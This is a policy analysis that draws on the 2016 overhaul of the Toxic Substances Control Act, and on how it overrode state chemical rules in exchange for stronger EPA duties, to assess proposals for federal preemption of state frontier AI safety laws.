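# What US chemical safety reform teaches about federal preemption of state frontier AI laws

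## What does it mean for a federal law to preempt state law?

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Congress and state legislatures can regulate many of the same products, and preemption determines whose rules a company must follow. It has been a central dispute in both chemical regulation and artificial intelligence (AI) policy. In 2016 Congress strengthened the main federal law on industrial chemicals and in exchange overrode some state chemical rules. Congress is now considering a law on the most advanced AI models, and it must decide whether that law should override state AI safety laws such as California's SB 53 and what federal requirements should come in return.

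### Express and implied preemption

The power to preempt comes from the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it, even when their own state's law conflicts with it. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, sorts the court decisions into two kinds.

Preemption is express when Congress writes the override of state law into the statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from enacting laws "related to a price, route, or service" of an airline. In 1992, the Supreme Court held that this clause barred a state from enforcing guidelines on the content and format of fare advertisements.

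A federal law can also preempt state law without an express clause, which is called implied preemption. In a hypothetical the Supreme Court has used, a federal law bans the sale of avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state bans the sale of those with less than 8 percent. No seller could obey both laws, so the federal one prevails. Courts also infer preemption where a state law obstructs the purpose of a federal one, and where federal regulation fills a whole field, as it does for nuclear safety. An express clause does not rule out implied preemption, so a drafter who wants to limit how much state law a federal law preempts has to consider both.

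Courts have sometimes presumed that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional power over health and safety. Adkins and colleagues describe the Supreme Court's use of this presumption as inconsistent, and several federal appeals courts now refuse to apply it to express preemption clauses. This makes the exact wording of those clauses more important.

Under the Constitution, Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures, so a preemption clause must work by creating a right or a duty for private parties. The airline clause meets this requirement because it gives carriers a federal right to set fares and routes free of state control. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, take the limit to mean that Congress cannot bar states from regulating a field without creating some federal scheme for the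 private actors in it. The airline example suggests that a deliberately light scheme can be enough.

### Floors, ceilings and savings clauses

A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed. Federal gift card law, for example, covers matters such as inactivity fees and expiry dates, and states may keep rules that protect cardholders more than the federal law does.

A federal ceiling prevents states from going further than federal law. The Federal Meat Inspection Act, for example, bars state requirements for slaughterhouses that are "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that the Act overrode California's extra requirements, even though slaughterhouses could have complied with both state and federal law. Under two other statutes with similar wording, the Court has let states keep requirements that match the federal ones.

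A savings clause protects a category of state law from preemption. The Federal Boat Safety Act of 1971 bars states from enforcing boat-safety regulations that differ from the federal ones. Under its savings clause, a company that complies with the federal rules can still be liable at common law, the judge-made law under which injured people sue for damages. In 2002 the Supreme Court relied partly on that clause when it allowed a boat-safety lawsuit to go ahead. So even where a state may be unable to write its own rule for boat makers, a jury there can still hold one liable.

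Most of the political argument is about ceilings. Supporters say that without one, a company selling nationwide may face overlapping or conflicting demands, and that a federal agency can gather expertise few states could afford. Opponents say that states can try out policies before the whole country adopts them, that citizens have more influence over a state legislature, and that state courts compensate people whom federal regulators failed to protect. Neither position depends much on the product being regulated. The outcome in a given case depends more on how good the federal rule is and whether it exists yet.

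### TSCA, EPA and frontier AI

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) is the main US law on industrial chemicals. It covers the manufacture, import, use and disposal of chemicals, but excludes pesticides, food, drugs, cosmetics and some other products. The same substance can therefore be covered for one use and not for another. For example, TSCA applies to bisphenol A when a factory makes polycarbonate plastic from it, but not to its use in contact with food. For most of its history the law produced little regulation. *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (Yen and Bowers, 2021) lists only eight chemicals or groups of chemicals already on the market in 1976 that the government had restricted under the law. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out parts of a rule on asbestos, reasoning that the government had to weigh the cost of a restriction before it could call a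 risk "unreasonable". The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, which amended TSCA in 2016, requires the government to judge risk without considering cost, and to consider cost later, when it chooses a restriction.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) carries out TSCA. Under the 2016 law, it chooses which chemicals to prioritize, publishes the scope of each study, evaluates the risk, and regulates any chemical that presents an unreasonable risk. Its options range from requiring a warning label to banning the chemical. Congress funds the work year by year, and EPA may charge manufacturers fees to cover part of the cost. TSCA does not allow EPA to delegate the evaluation or restriction of chemicals to the states, which regulate chemicals under their own laws. Much of the 2016 law's effect on the states depends on how far EPA has got through these steps with a particular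 chemical.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models, which statutes usually define by the amount of computing power used to train them. Lawmakers single them out because they could pose extreme risks, such as helping people without expert training build weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. Most state AI laws deal with other things. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count of 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024, most of them narrow, on subjects such as sexual imagery and political advertising. Depending on its wording, a preemption clause might reach only the few laws on frontier models or nearly all the laws in that count. This choice relates to an older dispute, which Ball (2025) lays out, over whether the law should regulate the models themselves or how people use them.

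### Overriding state law at once, or when an agency acts

A statute can override state law from the day it takes effect, or it can leave state law alone until a federal agency acts. Under the Federal Railroad Safety Act, for example, states may regulate rail safety until the federal government issues a rule or order "covering the subject matter". The Supreme Court applied that clause in 1993 to a lawsuit over a collision at a grade crossing. It barred the claim that the train had been going too fast, because federal regulators had set maximum speeds, but allowed the claim about inadequate warning devices at the crossing, because the federal rules did not cover that subject fully enough.

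The chemical law follows the railroad pattern. Its lasting override of state law applies only to a chemical that EPA has evaluated and then cleared or regulated, as Yen and Bowers explain. It also temporarily bars new state restrictions while EPA evaluates a high-priority chemical, one that the agency has formally selected for a full risk evaluation. This bar also depends on agency action, but at that stage the public has received only the start of a study. Congress had other choices. In 2015 the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, described positions ranging from no preemption to a complete federal takeover of the field on the day of enactment, which some in the industry wanted. EDF called the range "truly gigantic".

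Some AI proposals have had no trigger of this kind. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of almost all state laws that regulate AI. The text, reprinted in the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees*, started the ban "on the date of the enactment of this Act", without waiting for any federal rule, and the bill contained no federal rules to replace the state laws. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would impose federal duties on frontier developers and, for three years, bar state laws that specifically regulate AI development. Some of the federal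 provisions would depend on rules that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models, would still have to write. Unless the bar waited for those rules, a delay at CAISI would mean that part of the three years passed before they existed.

The trigger matters because it determines who is hurt by delay. EPA missed a key deadline in 2026, which left states free to regulate more than a dozen chemicals, according to Bloomberg Government's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026). Manufacturers who wanted a single national rule therefore had reason to be unhappy with the agency's pace. Under the 2025 moratorium, AI companies would have lost nothing if Congress delayed. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025), an article by a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, argues as one of its main objections that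 once the states are out of the way, Congress has less incentive to pass the federal framework that the moratorium's supporters promised. The article grants that there is a case for early preemption, since a bad state rule for a young technology can be hard to undo. It also accepts preemption without a federal rule where Congress has deliberately decided that nobody should regulate a well-defined subject, as it did with airline routes.

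### The comparison between chemicals and AI

Chemical regulation and AI regulation have a similar history. Federal rules were weak or absent, states acted first, and companies then asked Congress for one national rule. Michal Freedhoff, who helped negotiate the 2016 chemical safety law, recalled in Holland & Knight's *In the Headlines* (2026) that avoiding a patchwork of state laws was one of the main reasons chemical manufacturers supported it. AI companies have made much the same argument. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, asked the federal government to preempt state AI laws that risked "bogging down innovation", when more than 781 AI bills were pending in the states. In November 2025 President Trump called for one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State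 Regulatory Regimes", as quoted in a 2026 commentary from the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF).

The comparison between chemicals and frontier AI is imperfect. Congress had forty years of experience with TSCA when it amended the law, but it has never passed a statute on frontier AI safety. The executive branch has improvised instead. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop the AI company Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its model Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls this a de facto licensing regime. It also describes the transparency sections of the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as substantially identical. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is therefore weaker for frontier models than for AI as a whole. By December 4,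 2026, three serious frontier AI bills were before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of them would preempt stronger state laws, so in that respect all three would set floors.

Few writers on AI have drawn on chemical law, and most who have were writing about something other than preemption. *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (2020), a blog post, considers whether the registration and testing of hazardous substances could be a model for regulating AI. A more recent essay, *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, compares AI with PFAS, long-lasting synthetic chemicals whose harms came to light only after they had spread widely. The essay is about measuring risk, and its strongest point is that whoever chooses the default assumptions in a risk assessment largely controls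 the result. It also notes that the comparison is imperfect, because a small change to an AI model can alter how safe it is, and because limits on AI systems that produce text and images raise questions of free expression that limits on industrial chemicals do not.

Writers on AI preemption have mostly drawn on precedents other than TSCA. Fu and Phillips-Robins use aviation, car emissions, food labels, drugs and nuclear power, and Bullock uses airlines and electricity. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2024) cites the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 in favor of preemption. Drug approval is the usual precedent for federal licensing of models, although Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, found several areas where it fits frontier AI badly. The neglect of TSCA is a little surprising, because Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that Congress tends to act when an industry fears a growing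 number of state requirements more than any single federal rule, and the chemical industry before 2016 fits that description well.

The test for a trade of this kind, in either field, is what protection the public got, when it got it, and whether the states' loss of authority depended on it. The protection should bind someone, as a restriction on a chemical or an enforceable duty on an AI developer does. An agency's power to act later is worth less. Timing matters because a state may lose its rule years before the federal one takes effect, with no regulation in between. The last condition matters most when an agency is slow or unwilling to act. If states lose authority only once the agency acts, an agency that does nothing leaves state law in place, as happened with the warning devices at the railroad crossing. The 2025 moratorium would have suspended state AI laws on its first day, whether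 or not the federal government then regulated AI.

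## Why did the chemical industry ask for preemption, and what did it give up in 2016?

TSCA already had a clause overriding some state rules when the chemical industry began asking for preemption. Section 18 of the 1976 law blocked a state restriction once EPA had regulated the same chemical for the same risk, unless the state rule was identical to the federal one, was adopted under another federal law, or banned use of the chemical outright. *TSCA Reform, Preemption, and Manufacturer Influence* (Sheaffer 2017) quotes a chemicals lawyer who knew of no discussion of the clause in the previous thirty years. The clause took effect only when EPA acted, and EPA almost never did. Companies that wanted relief from state rules could therefore either persuade Congress to override state law without waiting for EPA or help create an EPA program that worked. Between 2009 and 2016 they tried for some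 of both.

### Forty years of unexamined chemicals

Under TSCA, a company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify EPA and wait up to 90 days, though it did not have to supply safety data. The 60,000 or so chemicals already on the market could stay there, and EPA had no duty to examine any of them. Jim Jones, who then ran EPA's chemical safety office, testified at the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Legislative Hearing on the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* (2015) that EPA could "do nothing in that respect and be in compliance".

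When EPA wanted to examine an old chemical, it usually lacked data. To make a company run tests, EPA had to write a formal regulation, which often took years, and it first had to find that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk. Marrapese, Watson and Amick (2026), in *What the "New TSCA" Has Accomplished*, point out that this finding often required the information the tests were meant to produce. By 2015 EPA had required testing of little more than 200 of the original 60,000 chemicals.

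Restricting a chemical was harder still. EPA had to weigh the risk against the cost of reducing it, then choose the "least burdensome" adequate restriction. Jones told the senators that this favored inaction and created "a very cost-biased standard", because EPA could easily put a dollar figure on the cost of a ban but not on most of the health benefits.

Jones counted five old chemicals that EPA had regulated or banned under this power, the last of them in 1990. Marrapese and colleagues accept only one rule as final and enforceable, which covered PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals that Congress had singled out in the statute. Yen and Bowers list eight restricted chemicals or groups. By any of these counts, EPA had regulated a tiny fraction of the chemicals on the market.

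### The asbestos ruling

In 1989, after ten years of work and a review of more than a hundred studies, EPA concluded that asbestos was a potential carcinogen at every level of exposure and banned the manufacture, import, processing and distribution of most products that contained it. Hastings, in *TSCA Reform and the Need to Preserve State Chemical Safety Laws*, reports EPA's estimate that the ban would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on the method of counting, at a cost of roughly $450 million to $800 million. That is about $2 million to $5.5 million per life.

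In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck down most of EPA's asbestos ban. TSCA required the least burdensome adequate regulation, and the court reasoned that a complete ban is the most burdensome kind. EPA could therefore choose a ban only after considering whether milder measures, such as warning labels or a ban on some products, would save a comparable number of lives at a lower cost. EPA had to work out the costs and benefits of each alternative, and it had not done so to the court's satisfaction. The court accepted that asbestos is hazardous but found that EPA lacked substantial evidence for banning it altogether.

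EPA could in principle have gone back and done the extra analysis. But according to *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety*, a factsheet from the advocacy group Toxic-Free Future, the agency in effect had to prove that it had analyzed every conceivable way of restricting asbestos. If EPA could not meet this standard for a substance with as much evidence against it as asbestos, it could do so for few others. EPA turned to voluntary agreements with companies, and Jones told the committee that it had regulated no existing chemical under this power in the 25 years since 1990.

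Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts gave the committee an example of the delay. The solvent TCE had contaminated drinking water in Woburn, where several children developed a rare leukemia. One of them, Jimmy Anderson, died in 1981. EPA finished its study of TCE's risks in 2014 but had still not banned the solvent under TSCA by the March 2015 hearing.

### The states fill the gap

California moved first with Proposition 65, a 1986 ballot measure that requires the state to list chemicals known to cause cancer or reproductive harm, and requires businesses to warn people they expose to a listed chemical. The law does not ban anything, but state regulators often publish the exposure level below which businesses need not warn anyone, and Sheaffer observes that these levels have become safety standards in practice.

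Most later state laws dealt with a single chemical or kind of product. New York banned TRIS, a flame retardant, from products for children under three. Washington State banned bisphenol A (BPA) from baby bottles and sports bottles. California's 2013 Safer Products Regulations were broader. They require manufacturers to compare a chemical of concern with possible substitutes and justify their choice. The state can restrict the chemical if the manufacturer does not switch to a safer one.

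Hastings cites a survey by Safer Chemicals, Healthy Families, a coalition of advocacy groups, that counted 71 chemical safety laws in 18 states between 2001 and 2010. Sixty-six had a single focus, and the laws generally had support from both parties. Sheaffer uses a wider count from the National Conference of State Legislatures that includes labeling laws. By that count, 38 states had at least one statute on chemicals or products containing them by January 2017. Thirteen of those states regulated flame retardants and twelve restricted BPA.

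At the 2015 hearing, even supporters of state action described a weakness in regulating one chemical at a time. Senator Jeff Merkley said that when Oregon tried to regulate one flame retardant, the industry brought out another from the same family of 209 chemicals. Lynn Goldman, a pediatrician who had run EPA's chemical office in the 1990s, noted that manufacturers had replaced BPA with bisphenol S, which is less studied and probably about as toxic. People in states without their own chemical laws also had little protection. Senator Tom Udall of New Mexico said that many states could not afford to do this work, since EPA put the cost of evaluating and regulating one chemical at $2.5 million or more.

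State laws also gave reformers leverage in Congress. The coalition behind the survey advised states to keep passing them, reasoning that industry's frustration with differing rules would help drive federal reform.

### What the industry asked for

By 2009, state laws seemed to be pushing the chemical industry to accept stronger federal regulation. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2010) wrote that the new laws made the benefit of a more assertive federal role hard for the industry to miss. Europe had also adopted a stricter system, and large American retailers were starting to drop products because of the chemicals in them.

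On August 4, 2009, the American Chemistry Council (ACC), the industry's main lobbying group, published ten principles for modernizing TSCA. Environmental Protection's *American Chemistry Council Calls for TSCA Overhaul* (2009), a trade-press report, names executives from Albemarle, Dow and Shepherd Chemical at the launch. The principles proposed that EPA decide, within set timeframes and without considering cost, whether high-priority chemicals were safe for their intended use. EPA could require new test data without first proving a risk or going through a long rulemaking. It would consider whether children needed an extra margin of safety, and it could impose controls ranging from labels to bans.

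None of the ten principles mentioned preemption, but the council raised concerns about state law in other statements. In October 2009 it warned of "a patchwork of state and federal laws", as reproduced in another trade publication, Powder & Bulk Solids (2009). In *It's Time to Modernize TSCA*, Dooley (2011), the council's president, testified that the public had lost confidence in the federal system. He blamed this loss of confidence for misinformation, for retailers and shoppers abandoning products, for lawsuits and for "ill-conceived" state and local laws. Chemicals may change hands many times and cross several state lines before reaching a finished product, so one state's rule can affect a whole supply chain. Dooley also argued that states lacked the scientific expertise and resources to regulate chemicals well.

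In the testimony, Dooley described a future in which a credible federal program would leave states "no longer motivated to act on their own". He did not ask Congress to forbid state rules, but he did say that the Constitution gave Congress, not the states, authority over this kind of commerce.

The testimony contains few figures on how much the patchwork of state rules cost. Sheaffer cites a survey of manufacturers from before the 2016 law in which 38.1 percent named conflicting state regulations as a top problem. Paperwork and ineffective or duplicative regulations were each named more often, at 46.2 percent. The survey shows that the complaint was common, but it measures opinions, not costs.

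### The first bills, 2012 to 2014

Senator Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, had been introducing versions of a reform bill, the Safe Chemicals Act, since 2005. One version cleared the Senate environment committee on July 25, 2012, without any Republican votes. The ACC objected to it. Richard Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, compared the bill line by line with the ACC's 10 principles and found a strong match. He concluded that the complaints were "more about politics than about substance" (Denison 2012, *The new Safe Chemicals Act fulfills every detail of ACC's 10 Principles*).

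The bill's treatment of state law suggests another explanation. In the 2013 version, which Hastings quotes, states could keep or adopt rules different from the federal ones unless a company could not comply with both. The bill was therefore a federal floor, and it would have given the industry a stronger EPA with almost no relief from the states. It satisfied the ten principles the council had written down and left out the uniform national market that Dooley had asked for in testimony. (Sheaffer reports that state officials opposed this bill too, as overly preemptive. That is hard to square with its text, and the objections fit the next bill much better.)

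The deadlock ended in 2013, when Lautenberg began working with David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican. Their Chemical Safety Improvement Act offered the industry far more on preemption. States could not impose new restrictions on a chemical once EPA had given it high priority, and their existing restrictions would be preempted when EPA completed its safety determination. As Denison later noted, even a low-priority designation would have preempted state rules. Yet the bill set no firm deadline for EPA's decisions, requiring only that EPA make them "in a timely manner". A state could therefore have waited indefinitely for a federal rule while barred from making a new one of its own.

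A state could apply to EPA for a waiver to keep or adopt a rule that the bill would otherwise override. To qualify, it needed compelling local conditions, sound science and a rule that did not unduly burden interstate commerce. Hastings doubted that a state could meet these requirements for a rule meant to protect its whole population rather than a particular polluted area.

Attorneys general from nine states wrote to the committee in July 2013 that the bill would "seriously jeopardize public health and safety". California Healthline's *Calif. Officials Object to Proposed Federal Bill Regulating Chemicals* lists the state programs that critics thought were at risk, including Proposition 65 and a ban on certain flame retardants. But a veteran of California's Green Chemistry Initiative told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works that most people who worked on the initiative early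 on would be proud to have prompted a national law.

House Republicans circulated their own draft, the Chemicals in Commerce Act, in early 2014, but it did not advance. Like the Senate compromise, it would have sorted chemicals into high and low priority and overridden state laws. Michael Moore, a Massachusetts state senator, testified for the National Conference of State Legislatures that it contained "onerous preemption language that would handcuff states". He also complained that it did not preserve state authority over air and water quality.

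### The fight over the 2015 Senate bill

Lautenberg died in 2013, and Udall took over the negotiations with Vitter. On March 10, 2015, they introduced S. 697, named after Lautenberg. Beveridge & Diamond's *Udall-Vitter TSCA Reform Bill Builds Momentum for Passage*, a law firm's summary, counts eight Democratic and nine Republican sponsors. The committee's Republican chairman, James Inhofe, called the bill's stronger health provisions the "necessary tradeoff for greater regulatory certainty" and said companies would be spared "50 different rulebooks".

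Most of the hearing that month was about a clause that barred states from adopting new restrictions on a high-priority chemical once EPA started to assess it. The whole process could take seven years. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse asked Jones whether any existing EPA chemical program displaced state rules before a federal rule existed. Jones said no and agreed that this would be new. Whitehouse called the interval a "death zone", in which nobody could regulate the chemical whatever its risk. Brian Frosh, the attorney general of Maryland, said that when the federal government preempts states, it usually tells them it has the problem covered, but here the message was "we are going to think about it. You sit back."

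Vitter answered some of the criticism by pointing out that the bill would permanently preserve state restrictions in place by January 1, 2015, and would leave newer ones in force until EPA reached a decision. Markey had suggested that companies could freeze state action by paying EPA to study a chemical, and Jones had agreed. But when Vitter questioned him, Jones confirmed that a chemical nominated this way would not trigger the freeze.

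The pace of review was harder to defend. The bill required EPA to start reviewing at least 25 chemicals within five years. EPA had identified about 1,000 that most needed assessment. Jones accepted Markey's calculation that the work would take more than a century at the minimum rate. Vitter replied that 25 was a minimum and that the bill gave EPA more money to go faster.

The bill also stopped states from enforcing rules identical to EPA's. Whitehouse pointed out that an identical rule cannot add to a patchwork, and Jones accepted the logic. This was the weakest part of the industry's case, since wanting one national standard is no reason to have fewer people enforcing it.

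Senator Barbara Boxer of California, the senior Democrat on the committee, opposed any preemption. She and Markey had introduced a rival bill, and she came to the hearing with a list of 450 organizations and eight state attorneys general who opposed S. 697. E&E News' *Perplexing longtime allies, son of legendary environmentalist defends negotiations with chemicals industry* quotes her calling the compromise "worse than current law". But some supporters of S. 697 had no stake in the industry. Goldman did not want to give the same testimony in another twenty years. Lautenberg's widow, Bonnie, said that most states, including New Jersey, had no meaningful protection of their own and were being held hostage by the few that did.

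In the same week, Hearst Newspapers reported that the file information in a draft circulated by Udall's office listed the American Chemistry Council as its origin. Canadian Manufacturing's *Bill updating U.S. chemical regulations sparks senate bickering* quoted Boxer as saying that a regulated industry should not be "so intimately involved in writing a bill that regulates them". The Nation's *Did the Chemical Industry Write Its Own Oversight Legislation?* reported the explanation given by Udall's office and the council, which was that the office had sent out the draft for comment and someone at the council had saved a copy and sent it back. Boxer's office and the Environmental Working Group, an advocacy group opposed to the bill, said that the copies they received carried the same information.

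File data of this kind can show whose computer a document passed through, but not who wrote the clauses. There is better evidence of the industry's influence in the council's television advertisement supporting Udall and in the donations to the bill's sponsors, who had received on average about 70 percent more from chemical companies than other senators. Neither fact shows whether the bill was a good trade.

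### The changes that won the votes

The committee approved a revised bill 15 to 5 on April 28, 2015. All eleven Republicans voted for it, as did four Democrats, including Whitehouse and Merkley, who had attacked the freeze on state action at the hearing. Denison (2015), in *UPDATED: Understanding Preemption in the Lautenberg Act*, describes the changes. States could again enforce rules identical to EPA's. The freeze would end when EPA decided whether a chemical was safe, so a state could act against an unsafe one while EPA wrote its rule. If EPA missed its deadline for that decision, or did not answer a waiver request within 90 days, the state would get its waiver automatically.

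The House passed a separate bill, H.R. 2576, by 398 votes to 1 in June 2015. It had no freeze and overrode state law only when EPA had finished with a chemical. The Senate passed its version by voice vote that December, and negotiators then had to reconcile the two. State officials kept pressing Congress during these months. Legal Newsline's *California AG asks Congress to keep states' authority in mind* reports that twelve attorneys general sent a letter praising Congress for taking action and asking it to limit any preemption.

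The final text kept the Senate's freeze, now usually called pause preemption, but narrowed it. The pause begins only when EPA publishes the scope document, which lists the hazards and uses the evaluation will cover. It did not apply to the first ten chemicals EPA chose, and it does not apply when a manufacturer requests the evaluation of a chemical from the Work Plan, EPA's existing list of priorities. Toxic-Free Future says negotiators added the Work Plan exception so that several recent and pending state actions could take effect. Sheaffer considers the protection of Proposition 65 and the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act essential to the deal.

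The House approved the final law by 403 votes to 12 on May 24, 2016. Boxer, too, ended up supporting it. The Senate passed it by voice vote on June 7, and President Obama signed it on June 22. The preemption terms had changed a good deal along the way:

| Bill | When state restrictions would give way | What would survive |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Chemicals Act (2013 version) | Only if a company could not obey both laws | Everything else, including stricter rules |
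| Chemical Safety Improvement Act (Senate, 2013) | New ones when EPA gave a chemical high priority; existing ones after its safety determination | Reporting rules, rules under other federal laws, and air, water and waste rules that did not restrict the chemical itself |
| Chemicals in Commerce Act (House draft, 2014) | Broadly as in the 2013 Senate compromise | Less state authority over air and water, according to state legislators |
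| S. 697 as introduced (March 2015) | New ones when EPA began its assessment; existing ones at final EPA action | Restrictions from before January 1, 2015, and actions under laws adopted by August 31, 2003 |
| S. 697 as amended in committee (April 2015) | The same, but the freeze ended with the safety determination | Restrictions from before August 1, 2015, the same older laws, and state rules identical to EPA's |
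| H.R. 2576 (House, June 2015) | At final EPA action only | Restrictions from before August 1, 2015, and actions under laws in effect on August 31, 2003 |
| The 2016 law | New ones from the scope document until EPA completes its evaluation; existing ones at final EPA action | Restrictions in place by April 22, 2016, and actions under the same older laws |

The 2013 compromise had no grandfather clause to keep older state rules in force. Each later version of the Senate bill protected more of these rules, and the final cutoff date for protection fell only two months before the President signed the law.

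### What each side of the bargain contained

The industry's gains and concessions in the final law were these:

| What the industry gained | What the industry conceded |
|---|---|
| A lasting override of state restrictions, including state bans, once EPA clears a chemical use or regulates it | Older state restrictions stay in force, and states may enforce rules identical to EPA's |
| A pause on new state restrictions while EPA evaluates a high-priority chemical | Mandatory reviews: ten chemicals within 180 days, twenty high-priority ones within three and a half years, and a new one each time EPA finishes one |
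| The right to request an EPA evaluation of a chemical, at the manufacturer's expense | Deadlines: three years for an evaluation and two for a rule, with limited extensions, and members of the public can sue if EPA is late |
| A risk test that asks whether a risk is "unreasonable", and not the stricter test used for pesticides | A health-only risk test, which excludes cost and covers vulnerable groups such as children and workers; the "least burdensome" requirement is gone |
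| Testing in stages, normally with simple screening first | Testing by order, without a formal regulation |
| A better-funded EPA, able to finish the reviews that trigger the lasting override | Fees to cover part of EPA's costs |

Some of the items in the right-hand column were smaller concessions than they seem. The ACC had endorsed a health-only safety decision, fixed timeframes and easier testing in 2009, seven years before the law passed, without publicly asking for preemption in return. The wording of the risk test also mattered to the industry. Critics had wanted the test from pesticide law, "reasonable certainty of no harm", which EPA's pesticide office reads as a cancer risk of no more than one in a million. Ken Cook of the Environmental Working Group told the Senate committee that the chemical industry did not want that standard. The 2016 law's test, "unreasonable risk" judged without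 considering cost, had no track record, and Jones said its meaning would depend on how EPA applied it.

The industry also accepted terms that went beyond the 2009 principles. It agreed to new fees toward EPA's budget, while the principles had called only for adequate funding. It also accepted a minimum number of reviews and the public's right to sue over missed deadlines, which the principles did not include. These terms bound EPA more than they bound any company, so their value to the public would depend on whether EPA kept to them.

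The fees helped both EPA and manufacturers. Jones told the committee that EPA could carry out the Senate bill with the fees it contained but not without them. A manufacturer that expected EPA to clear its chemical also had reason to want the agency well funded, because state restrictions would be permanently preempted only when EPA finished its work.

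## Which state chemical rules does the 2016 law override, and which does it spare?

Section 18 of TSCA, as amended in 2016, overrides state rules one chemical at a time. Until EPA acts on a chemical, states, cities and counties may restrict it under their own laws. Once EPA acts, whether a state rule survives depends on what EPA decided, which uses it studied, what kind of rule the state wrote and when the state wrote it. In the Senate's final debate, Senator Boxer told state officials that they could still act if the agency did nothing: "You are free to act with a bad EPA" (Congressional Record, *TSCA Modernization Act of 2015*, 2016).

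### The three federal actions that override state law

Section 18, which the U.S. Code prints as 15 U.S.C. 2617, attaches a lasting override to three kinds of EPA action.

Among other state rules, the 2016 law overrides testing requirements that duplicate EPA's. When EPA requires a company to produce information about a chemical, a state may not require information that is "reasonably likely" to be the same. If EPA orders a study of whether a solvent damages the liver, a state cannot order a second liver study, but it can still require a study of the solvent's effects on fish.

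The law also overrides some state notice requirements. If EPA labels a use of a chemical a "significant new use" and requires companies to notify the agency before they begin it, a state may not require its own notice of the same use.

These two provisions mainly spare companies duplicate paperwork. Congress fought over the override of state restrictions, which lawyers usually call final-action preemption. A state may not adopt or keep enforcing a ban or limit on making, processing, distributing or using a chemical once an EPA rule restricting the chemical takes effect, or once a formal EPA determination that it does not present an unreasonable risk takes effect.

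After EPA finds that a chemical presents an unreasonable risk, it must write a rule, and states can keep their restrictions and add new ones until that rule takes effect. The advocacy group EDF says in its short guide *What is Preempted and Not Preempted* (2016) that EPA's decisions on new chemicals, about 700 of which reach the market each year, never override state law. That is true of state bans and limits, but the law's testing provision also covers EPA orders on new chemicals, so an order could still override a state's demand for the same data.

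### Why a finding of safety also blocks the states

Under the 2016 law, an EPA finding that a chemical poses no unreasonable risk blocks state restrictions as firmly as a federal ban does, although the finding gives the public no new protection. This was a considerable change from the 1976 clause, under which federal law overrode a state restriction only after EPA had regulated the same chemical.

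Senator Inhofe told the Senate that such findings should be "determinative" and that states and localities should not reinterpret them one by one. There is a reasonable case for this, since EPA must base the finding only on risks to health and the environment, without weighing costs. Manufacturers would also gain little from passing a full federal evaluation if every state could reopen the question, and the industry would have had less reason to support a stronger EPA.

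The case against this preemption is that scientists often disagree about how dangerous a chemical is, and a state that disagrees with EPA can no longer act on its own reading of the evidence. EPA's finding also depends on its assumptions. In September 2025, EPA proposed to assume in most circumstances, when evaluating workplace risks, that workers wear compliant protective equipment. Mondaq's *EPA to Revise TSCA Risk Evaluation Framework for Existing Chemicals in 2026* describes this as a return to the approach of the first Trump administration. EPA will find fewer unreasonable risks if it assumes workers wear respirators and gloves. Where it finds none for a use of a chemical, states lose the power to restrict that use, even if workers don't wear the equipment.

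States cannot restrict a use covered by a federal rule more strictly than EPA does, so a state cannot ban a use if EPA chose to require a warning label instead. EPA can also exempt a critical use from its rule. The Democratic senators who negotiated the law acknowledged, in a statement in the Congressional Record, that any such exemption lets some unreasonable risk continue. A state probably could not ban an exempted use either, because that use is still part of EPA's final action.

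### The override reaches only what EPA considered

Congress limited the override to the "hazards, exposures, risks, and uses or conditions of use" that EPA's final action includes. A condition of use is any circumstance in which EPA determines that people intend, or can reasonably be expected, to make, distribute, use or dispose of a chemical. If EPA studies and regulates a solvent only as a paint stripper, a state can still ban it as a dry-cleaning fluid. The law firm K&L Gates gives a similar example in its client alert *The "Most Contentious Issue"* (2016).

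The boundary is less clear for a use that EPA has studied but its rule does not restrict. In a prepared exchange with Inhofe, Senator Vitter said the rule is still EPA's final action on that use. He reasoned that EPA's rule must remove every unreasonable risk from the chemical, so EPA must consider any use the rule leaves alone acceptable. Section 18's wording allows this reading but does not require it, and a court might give little weight to an exchange between two supporters of the bill.

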